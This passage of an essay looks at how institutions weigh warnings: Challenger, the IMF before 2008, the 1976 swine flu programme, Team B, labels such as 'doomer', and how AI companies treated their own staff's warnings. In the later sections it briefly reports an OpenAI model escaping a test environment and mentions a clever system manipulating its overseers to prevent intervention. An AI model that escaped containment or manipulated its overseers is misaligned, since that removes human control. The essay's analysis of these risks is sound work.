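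None of Thiokol's engineers spoke in favour of launching, so Boisjoly was not in a minority among them. His view became a minority one only as managers passed it upwards. William Lucas, the director of NASA's Marshall centre, heard the next morning that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two organisations had resolved it. The officials above Mulloy and his manager in the launch chain heard nothing about the concern. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have stopped the countdown if he had known, but that is easy to say after a fatal accident. Hardy's remark is better evidence because he made it before the launch. It suggests that Thiokol could have prevented the disaster by keeping to its first recommendation.

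The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a major customer, and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems in-house instead of reporting them. Ten years later, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that nobody had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives or broken NASA's rules. Engineers had found damage to the rings on early flights, analysed it, judged it to be within a safe margin and flown again, and each safe return made it easier to approve the next flight. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

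Much of the testimony supports her. NASA's booster project did not classify ring erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no anomaly reports that might have alerted senior officials. Mulloy waived a formal launch constraint on the seals for six flights in a row. Even Boisjoly opened his presentation with a chart from an earlier briefing that gave the reasons for continuing to fly.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem was communication, letting Boisjoly call the programme's top officials directly might have saved the crew. If Vaughan is right, a senior official who took his call would have consulted the usual experts and heard that some O-ring damage was normal. Both factors probably contributed, since even an official willing to reopen the question could not have done so without hearing of the engineers' objection.

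### The IMF before the financial crisis

Unlike Boisjoly, a company engineer far from the launch decision, Raghuram Rajan was the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In August 2005 he told a Federal Reserve conference at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that financial innovation could make the world's financial system more fragile. He argued that traders and fund managers had growing incentives to take risks, and that a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to one another and cause a full-blown liquidity crisis. Much of this happened within three years.

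Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told the conference that the premise of Rajan's paper was "slightly Luddite". This misrepresented Rajan, who accepted that innovation could spread risk more widely and whose complaint was about incentives. But Summers did not work for the IMF, so his remark does not explain why Rajan's colleagues there did nothing with the warning.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) found that Rajan's speech influenced neither the IMF's work programme nor its main publications, although he repeated his views elsewhere and the IMF posted the speech on its website. Staff most often told the evaluators that they had thought the danger improbable. That did not rebut Rajan's warning, because he had himself described the downturn as unlikely but very costly. Some staff said that colleagues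 resented Rajan for taking the lead on financial questions. Nobody was clearly responsible for following up on the speech.

For years before the crisis, IMF staff had also warned governments that trade imbalances could cause a sudden fall in the dollar, but when the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety. Staff ran a regular exercise to find countries vulnerable to a crisis, but it covered only emerging markets, and some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell rich countries that they were on the list. A version designed in 2009 would have picked out the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland from 2006 data, though the IMF Independent Evaluation Office concedes that the designers of that version already knew where the crisis had struck.

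The evaluators blamed groupthink, deference to the expertise of rich countries' officials, and a belief that large advanced economies were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. They also found that departments did not share information and that incentives were poor. Several senior staff said that a strong contrarian view could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. This incentive is close to what the model of reputational herding predicts, and it is the best-supported of the causes because the staff were describing their own situation.

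IMF staff accepted the recommendations but disputed some of the diagnosis. They wrote that "groupthink" was "as much a description as an explanation", and suggested that their colleagues had considered contrarian views but wrongly judged that the much larger body of mainstream evidence outweighed them. Most financial experts of every background had also missed the crisis, and the staff said the few who foresaw it were mainly economists with doctorates from American and British universities. The staff also said they had lacked data on banks' hidden exposures. The evaluators had already replied that the IMF misread much of the data it did have, and that it praised some financial systems without waiting for more data.

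The staff are right that an evaluator can always find groupthink after a group has been wrong. Their claim to have weighed the contrary views is harder to accept, because they point to no written answer to Rajan. A page of reasons written in 2005 would have shown whether his colleagues had rejected his argument or neglected it. The staff also warned that if the IMF emphasised risks more often, staff might recite them as a formality, raise more false alarms and lose governments' attention.

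### A pandemic that never came

In February 1976 laboratory tests identified swine flu in four army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom had died. Blood samples later suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country. Vaccinations began in October, and officials stopped them in December after seeing evidence linking them to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal condition. More than 40 million people had taken the vaccine by then, but no swine flu pandemic occurred.

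In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the decision at the request of Ford's opponents, who had since taken office. Most of the experts who advised the government at a meeting on 10 March privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected influenza specialists, thought it very likely. The experts did not argue about these estimates at the meeting. David Sencer, the director of the federal Center for Disease Control, then wrote a memorandum describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans".

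Officials thus had a forecast that none of the experts had made. Even Kilbourne expected a fairly mild pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg note that some of the others may have seen a 2% chance of spread and, separately, a 2% chance that the disease would be as severe as in 1918, for a combined chance of 1 in 2,500.

Among the experts, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, came closest to dissenting. He urged caution about the vaccine, asking at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the doses instead. He spoke so mildly that some colleagues barely remembered his question, and Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not press him to elaborate. Sencer's staff had a serious objection to stockpiling, since the vaccine took two weeks to work and flu could cross the country by air in less. But Sencer's memorandum tied the decision to make the vaccine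 to the decision to give it. Manufacturers had to order eggs within about two weeks to make the vaccine in time, while the government could have waited months to decide whether to use it.

Buying the vaccine is easier to defend than the outcome suggests. The programme's estimated cost was $134 million, including $100 million for the vaccine itself. At odds of one in 2,500, a disease that killed a million people would cause 400 deaths on average, so the programme would have cost $335,000 per expected death prevented. At odds of one in 50, the figure falls to $6,700. These figures are for a perfect vaccine and leave out side effects, but they show why a sensible official might have paid for doses that would probably never be needed. Stockpiling the doses would have saved little money, but it would have spared millions of healthy people an injection until there was a second outbreak.

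In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg describe how another adviser, Reuel Stallones, explained the logic of the March meeting. He drew four boxes, one for each combination of pandemic or no pandemic and programme or no programme, and counted avoidable harm only in the box with a pandemic and no programme. He therefore counted no harm from a false alarm, leaving out side effects, public trust and the work that health departments would have to set aside.

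They recommend that officials answer Alexander's question before committing, by stating what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead. Ford had no such standard. By July no further outbreak had appeared, but his advisers still told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, which gave him no reason to reconsider. Sencer and the assistant health secretary, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to estimate that probability.

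### Team B

The other episode of 1976 began when the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, complained that the annual intelligence estimates understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, agreed to let three panels of outsiders, known together as Team B, examine the secret data behind the estimates. Two panels studied technical questions. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and concluded that the Soviet Union was building its forces to fight and win a nuclear war.

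The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), approved of outside review but criticised this example of it. The committee said the conclusion of the panel on objectives was "predetermined" because its members all came from one part of the range of opinion. The intelligence agencies had sent fairly junior analysts to debate prominent and articulate opponents, and someone had leaked one-sided accounts to the press. The technical panels worked much better, and both sides conceded points. Pipes and his colleagues on the objectives panel sincerely held their views, but a panel made up entirely of dissenters can become as uniform as the institution it was meant to correct.

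The committee declined to say which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate. He and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought Team B had been needed. Wallop said the agencies had wrongly predicted first that the Soviets would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, and then that they would not go far beyond the American total. Until shortly before then, the agencies had confined dissenting views to small footnotes. Senator Gary Hart thought the Team B exercise was a political effort to produce a bleaker estimate, and said it had intimidated people with more balanced views.

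Later evidence went against Team B on several points. Anne Cahn, who studied its declassified report in the 1990s, found that it had predicted perhaps 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the Soviets had about 235. Team B also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. If a threat can be inferred despite a lack of evidence, almost no finding can count against it. Team B's members argued fairly that past estimates had been too low, but this did not establish what Soviet leaders intended or how many weapons they would build next. Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints extracts and argues that some of the faults Team B criticised persist in American intelligence.

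### What can be learned from chosen cases

*Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, is the best-known attempt to turn such histories into advice. Clarke had warned the White House about al-Qaeda before September 2001. The book describes experts who foresaw disasters, including the flooding of New Orleans, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud, and uses their cases to list signs that a warning deserves attention. The expert typically has proven technical knowledge, reasons from data, feels personally responsible and is often anxious or abrasive. The danger is often unprecedented, and critics tend to dismiss it without examining the evidence. Clarke and Eddy then apply the list to people warning of future dangers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns about AI.

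Boisjoly fits this description well. But Kilbourne was an eminent specialist who urgently wanted the country to act, and Pipes was an expert on Russia who challenged an official consensus. A book about vindicated experts cannot show whether mistaken ones share these signs. If 90% of vindicated experts and 80% of mistaken ones had a trait, finding it in someone would raise a 5% chance that their warning was true to only 5.6%. The signs that fit AI catastrophe best, an unprecedented danger and critics who have not studied it, would fit a mistaken forecast equally well. Clarke and Eddy's list may help an official decide whose evidence to read first, but the official cannot use it to work out how likely a warning is to be true.

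In *Warning about War*, Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto compare many warnings about each of the conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine, and ask which ones persuaded officials and why. They question the habit of blaming the recipients, since some warnings were less clear or credible at the time than they later seemed. For example, the most famous warning about Rwanda came in January 1994, when Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force there, cabled New York that an informant had described preparations to kill Tutsis. The warning was true, but it relied on one man, and Dallaire himself wrote that he could not rule out a trap.

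All four of these conflicts broke out, so the comparison can help explain why officials believed one warning and not another, but it can't be used to estimate how often such warnings are right. It also doesn't excuse everyone who received a warning. UN headquarters could have treated the cable as uncertain and still done more to check it.

Some failures recur in both the neglected warnings and the false alarms. Messages changed as they moved up the hierarchy. At NASA, an engineering recommendation against launching became a concern that colleagues had already resolved, and in the swine flu case a possibility became a certainty. Experts also did not share their probability estimates or had none. Thiokol's managers had one evening to decide and Ford had about two weeks, though much of the urgency in Ford's case was unnecessary. Nobody was responsible for answering Rajan at the IMF or Alexander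 in 1976.

These failures accompanied both kinds of error, so an institution cannot use them to judge whether a particular warning is true. Correcting them should still improve decisions in either case. Groupthink is a poor test for the same reason. The IMF's evaluators used the term for economists who missed a crisis, while Neustadt and Fineberg used it for expert panels that oversell a danger.

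A single case can disprove a general rule. Rajan's experience shows that seniority does not guarantee a proper hearing, and Team B's shows that a challenge to complacent experts can go too far. But famous cases cannot establish a base rate or prove that heeding a neglected warning would have prevented the harm. Delaying the launch until the weather warmed would probably have saved Challenger's crew that week, but the joint would still have been faulty. If the IMF had adopted Rajan's view in 2005, it would still have had to persuade governments that trusted their own regulators.

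## The labels applied to people who warn about AI

When Lawrence Summers called the premise of Rajan's warning "slightly Luddite", he gave the audience a reason to discount the warning without answering it. Critics apply many such labels to people who warn about AI. "Alarmist" and "doomer" describe the person's temperament, and "Luddite" describes their attitude to technology. Critics also compare the people warning to a cult, their forecasts to science fiction, and their motives to those of a salesman. Some of these labels contain useful evidence about the person warning, but none shows that the forecast is wrong.

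### Where "doomer" came from

In the mid-2000s, "doomer" was slang on internet forums for people who expected oil production to peak and society to collapse. Some of them used it for themselves. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the word into a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had given up on life. The word reached a wider public in 2019, when Jonathan Franzen argued in the New Yorker that it was too late to avert climate catastrophe. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected to "doomist" writing because he thought it led to inaction, as denial does.

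The word "doomer" still suggests resignation, but most people who warn about AI are asking for safety research, regulation or a pause. Accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, often use the word as an insult. An interviewee told TechTarget that it works as "a group signifier", marking the speaker as a fellow accelerationist.

A few people have accepted the label "doomer". Borretti (2026), in *The Education of a Doomer*, describes moving from optimism about AI to extreme concern, partly because workers whom nobody needs can no longer resist a government by withholding their labour. Many others prefer to be called advocates of AI safety, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reproduces the opening of an MIT Technology Review article based on 20 interviews. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *some reasons to not say doomer*, objects that the word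 turns a belief, which new evidence could change, into an identity that people defend. One reader replied that "doomer" would remain the most descriptive term until the people it describes agreed on another.

The label "doomer" is not very descriptive, because nobody has agreed how pessimistic a doomer must be. One essayist had assumed it meant someone who put the probability of catastrophe above 80%, then found at a party that other people understood the word differently. Going by AI Impacts' 2023 survey, "doomer" could describe more than a third of AI researchers or a small fringe, depending on the threshold.

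### The labels as arguments

After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". Both men treated a forecast about AI capabilities as the whole case for concern. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Obsolete's author that the case "isn't about imminence", and AI's progress in 2026 has made the two men's verdict look premature even on pace. A gloomy person may well overestimate dangers in general. An institution can check this by scoring the person's other forecasts, which is more informative than the label "doomer".

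In June 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to humanity. Nature's editors would have needed extraordinary confidence to dismiss the danger, and he doubts they had the expertise to justify it. The argument is sound, but it shows only that an institution should examine the warning, not that it should pay for any particular precaution.

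Calling someone a "Luddite" or a "decel" (someone who wants to decelerate AI) attributes their forecast to a dislike of technology. That is an odd explanation for Evan Hubinger's warnings of extinction, since he works at Anthropic. Enthusiasm can distort judgement as easily as dislike. Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, admits to being drawn towards beliefs about AI that suit an upbeat, pro-technology person. Officials who discount a warning because its author dislikes technology should discount reassurance from enthusiasts to a similar degree.

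The comparison with a cult has more substance. In July 2023 the Washington Post quoted critics who said that claims about an AI apocalypse "sound closer to a religion than research". *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) describes a subculture within the industry that believes it is building "a machine god". *Red Lines* (Wallens, 2026), published a month later, connects the warnings to "TESCREAL", an acronym for a set of futurist movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

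People who share friends, employers and reading lists tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the errors of ten forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as that of two independent forecasters. This is a good reason not to judge a forecast by how many people agree with it, whether they are sceptical or worried about AI. But it does not identify a mistake in the forecasters' argument.

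Calling a forecast science fiction is a weak argument against it. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the technology critic Paris Marx as calling apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline". Novelists described journeys to the moon long before anyone made one, but they have also described many things that never happened, so a forecast's resemblance to fiction is not evidence either way. Fiction may still affect how likely a danger seems, which is a reason to ask how someone arrived at a probability. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one participant said that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

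### What a motive proves

The most common accusation in 2026 has been that the warnings are advertising. The subtitle of *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) refers to a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". In September, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had all called for slower AI development, Lennard (2026) asked in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* whether these calls were more hype to attract investment.

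A financial interest is a legitimate reason to give a warning less weight. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real. A disinterested scientist would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so a warning from that scientist should raise the official's estimate to 32%. An executive who gains from alarm might warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so that warning should raise the estimate only to about 7%. If the executive would say the same thing in either case, the warning is worthless as evidence, and the estimate should stay at 5% rather than fall below it.

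It is also unclear whether AI companies would use warnings about AI to avoid regulation or to seek it. Nature's editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Other critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, exaggerating the danger to obtain rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Each accusation may be true of some company at some time, but a critic who can switch between them can find a selfish motive in anything a company does. Tobacco and energy companies, by contrast, usually played down the dangers of their products. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings, whereas a successful advertising campaign would be expected to raise them.

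### Outsiders and insiders

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Tenbarge pointed out that Coxon had reportedly been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, found it odd that the resignation of "a junior researcher" could start such a panic.

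Critics also discount warnings from more senior people. Lennard suspects the chief executives because they are rich and run the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, but Ball objects that his claims about machine consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. The standfirst of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) says that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". Yet people outside the industry are told that they lack expertise. The Washington Post described the whole concern as a product of "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture".

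Some of these objections are fair, and no single critic makes all of them. Ball, for example, thinks that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. But an institution that accepted every objection would dismiss everyone who warns about AI.

Institutions can avoid arguing over labels by asking what kind of knowledge a claim depends on. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to an incident in which an OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment. Ball replied that anyone could have told that story, since it needed no inside knowledge. If so, anyone can also assess it, and neither Coxon's short career nor his motives matter much. They would matter more if he had reported something only staff could see, such as a safety test the company had skipped. Nobody has a proven record of estimating the probability of extinction, whether they build AI systems or study them from outside.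 Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger had reached his figure of more than 10%, a question an institution would ask if it gave him a proper hearing.

Warners also face a dilemma over tone, because both calm and alarm can make them less convincing. Wennerberg presumes that AI safety researchers are sincere but finds them hard to believe because they discuss the end of humanity in calm, technical language. He thinks Hubinger announced the risk as though it were a fun fact. Members of the protest group Stop AI have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody doubts their sincerity, but Wennerberg thinks they seem a little mad. Tone is a poor guide to whether a forecast is right, since patients don't usually suspect a doctor of inventing a frightening diagnosis just because she gives it calmly.

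### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

The most substantial criticism concerns the effect of the warnings rather than the character of the people who give them. Ball wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes, the generation of child abuse images and the violation of artists' copyright, and fears that apocalyptic claims distract from these harms. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who says such claims may hide real dangers whether or not anyone intends it. Lennard adds that the chief executives spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms, two problems for which the companies could be held responsible straight away.

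Ball also argues that catastrophic language misplaces the blame. Many journalists reported that the OpenAI model in Coxon's example had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell countered that the company had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that its staff could have shut the model down if they had been paying attention. This is a strong point about responsibility, but it gives little reassurance about the future, because people who fear a loss of control also worry that companies will be careless with capable systems.

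Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct three arguments that critics make in the media. Two resemble Mitchell's reply. One is that the danger comes from human failings, so correcting those is enough. The other is that people will have many chances to intervene before AI can threaten them. Swoboda and colleagues answer that identifying which failings matter may require studying catastrophic scenarios, and that the later chances to intervene may disappear if a system is clever enough to manipulate the people in charge. The second answer assumes that superintelligence is possible, so it will not persuade critics who doubt that.

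The third argument Swoboda and colleagues examine is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. On this view, such talk attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, focuses companies' public statements on the future, and draws legislators towards hypothetical systems, so present harms get less attention. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of these steps. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The researchers concede that trade-offs can occur. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

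Their evidence predates the wave of warnings in 2026, and much of it consists of single examples. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. By the standard set out above, his affiliation is a reason to check the examples more carefully but not to reject the analysis.

The best direct test of whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe,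 by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In one experiment, ratings of how serious present harms would be fell by 0.42 points out of ten, which hinted at a distraction effect, but this did not recur in the larger experiment that followed.

Given these results, worrying about extinction probably doesn't stop readers from worrying about deepfakes. The results are weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and treats the effects on agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. Answering it would require counting hearings, grants and new rules before and after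 each wave of warnings.

Another criticism, made in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, is that wealthy countries' focus on extinction can hide harms already under way in poorer ones, including disinformation in Kenya. All these critics may be right about priorities without being right about the probability of catastrophe. A minister could accept that extinction takes up too much time and still think the risk is 5%.

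### Labels for sceptics

People who warn about AI also use dismissive language about those who disagree with them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's Newsnight that anyone who refused to listen to the experts' warnings would have to be a "moron", as Ball reports. Daniel Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". In the online discussion of the word "doomer", one reader predicted that critics would answer, "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers".

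"Denier" is particularly misleading here. It suggests that someone is rejecting an established fact, such as that smoking causes cancer, but AI researchers' estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty. A superforecaster who gives extinction a 0.38% chance is making a forecast, not denying a fact. Similar disputes have arisen in other fields. In *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, critics of mainstream research on non-native species object that leading biologists have accused them of "science denialism" and compared them to people who question the harm done by smoking. If most experts in a company or ministry are worried about AI, a label like this could silence the minority who are not.

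### Whether labels change belief

Nobody appears to have tested how the word "doomer" affects a forecast's credibility. The closest evidence concerns the phrase "conspiracy theory", which many scholars had assumed would discredit any claim it described. The psychologist Michael Wood tested this assumption in two experiments, reported in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016). In the first, 150 Americans rated the likelihood of various claims about secret abuses of power. The average rating was 2.46 out of five whether the questionnaire called the claims "conspiracy theories" or "ideas". In the second, 802 people read an invented news story about a Canadian election. Those whose headline mentioned "conspiracy theories" rated the credibility of the accusations at 4.81 out of seven, about the same as the 4.89 from those whose headline mentioned "corruption allegations".

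More contemptuous wording may have more effect. Dentith, Husting and Orr (2023), in *Does the Phrase “Conspiracy Theory” Matter?*, asked 1,000 Americans whether Lee Harvey Oswald had acted alone in killing President Kennedy. Strong support for the view that others were involved was 47.8% when the statement did not mention conspiracy theories, 51.4% when it described the "conspiracy theory" as justified, and 29.6% when it described the view as an "unjustified belief" and "just another conspiracy theory".

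The drop is large, but the wording may not account for all of it. In the third version, people had to disagree with the statement to support the theory, and many survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Dentith and colleagues caution that other differences between the statements may also have mattered. If the result holds, calling someone a doomer might do little by itself, but calling them "just another doomer" could do real damage.

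People may also apply a label because they already disbelieve the claim. The British Psychological Society's *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people from believing* describes a study of 199 students, who were more likely to call a statement a conspiracy theory the less they believed it. Similarly, an official who calls a colleague a doomer may have already rejected the forecast.

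Accusations about motive seem to sway people more than labels do. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students and 199 other adults a series of unfamiliar scientific claims, some followed by a criticism. The table shows how much each criticism changed people's attitude to the claim on a six-point scale.

| Criticism | Students | Other adults |
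|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist had a conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist had faked data in earlier work | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist trained at a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

A conflict of interest damaged a finding's credibility as much as a flaw in the study did, while attacks on competence had no clear effect. People were right to take the conflict into account, but a consultancy fee does not undermine a finding the way a missing control group does. If the same is true of AI, saying "they are selling a product" will discredit a warning more than saying "they are only junior staff". Specialists may be less easily swayed. Barnes and colleagues cite a study in which scientists cared much more about a researcher's methods than about who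 funded the work.

Labels may have their greatest effect on what people are willing to say. *Call it a conspiracy* suggests that the phrase "conspiracy theory" can make people less willing to voice a belief, even if they still hold it. In an analysis of online comments, *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* found that people rarely applied the phrase to their own views and often argued when others did. Academics who risk their reputations by talking about self-improving AI face the same pressure. An institution can reduce this pressure by recording a forecast without labeling the person who holds it.

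## How AI companies have treated warnings from their own staff and reviewers

An AI company employs many of the people best placed to judge its safety, so it decides whether to answer their warnings and how to treat the people who raise them. Outsiders mostly learn about these warnings when somebody leaves. Suppose 100 employees each raise a concern in a year, managers settle 90 of the concerns, and two of the ten unsatisfied employees resign in public. Newspapers will report the two resignations, but not the 90 settled concerns or the eight employees who gave up quietly. The known cases therefore show how companies behave in a public dispute, but not how often they handle a warning well.

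### Two departures from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They warned that ever-larger language models would absorb prejudice from online text, use a lot of energy and produce fluent writing that people would mistake for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had reviewed it and what they objected to, and said that if Google did not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her.

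Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said it ignored work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had submitted it for review only a day before their deadline. The first objection was about the paper's content, so anyone could check it against the paper. But Gebru had asked to discuss the objections to its content before the decision, and staff received Dean's explanation after she had gone. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused. The paper came out in March 2021.

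Geoffrey Hinton left Google on good terms in 2023. He said the company had acted very responsibly, and that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied that the company remained committed to a responsible approach. Nobody appears to have silenced Hinton, but even he, one of the most eminent scientists in the field, did not feel free to speak while he was an employee. Loyalty can keep staff from voicing dissent even at a company that never punishes it.

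### OpenAI's exit terms

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team responsible for finding ways to control AI systems smarter than people. In 2023, the company promised this work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Altman's reply did not resolve the complaint about computing power, which OpenAI could have settled by publishing how much the team had received.

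Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts have a better record than most, had left a month earlier because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

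The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within days OpenAI released most former staff from the promise and said it would not cancel their shares. While the terms were in force, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because the contract bound them.

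OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of its researchers, that spring, saying he had leaked information. He said the company had earlier given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right because only the company holds the relevant personnel records.

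### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in which they asked AI companies to accept four principles. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

The letter's first request was that companies neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and that they not punish such criticism by withholding money or shares that people had already earned. Companies have made more progress on this request than on the others. OpenAI had dropped its restrictive terms shortly before the letter. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, though not tied to shares,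 and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, its main safety framework, Anthropic promised that no such clause would prevent people from raising safety concerns in public or from disclosing that the clause existed.

The second principle calls for a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it, with a route to the board. Both arrangements are mainly internal, and neither provides the independent expert body, which would be the most useful part for a dissenter whose managers have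 already rejected the argument. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that, of the seven companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

The third principle asks companies to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets. Practice has probably changed more than written policy here. In 2024, nearly half of a group of 13 stayed anonymous, while in 2026 hundreds of employees put their names to "Pacing the Frontier". But the later statement was much safer to sign because senior executives supported it and it criticised no company by name.

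Under the fourth principle, companies would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate internal process, once one exists. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's 2024 commitments include this promise. Companies can reasonably object that an employee could honestly believe a danger justified publishing details that would help a competitor or an attacker. An independent body able to receive confidential information would meet much of that objection. The second principle calls for such a body, but companies have left it out.

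### A resignation that colleagues endorsed

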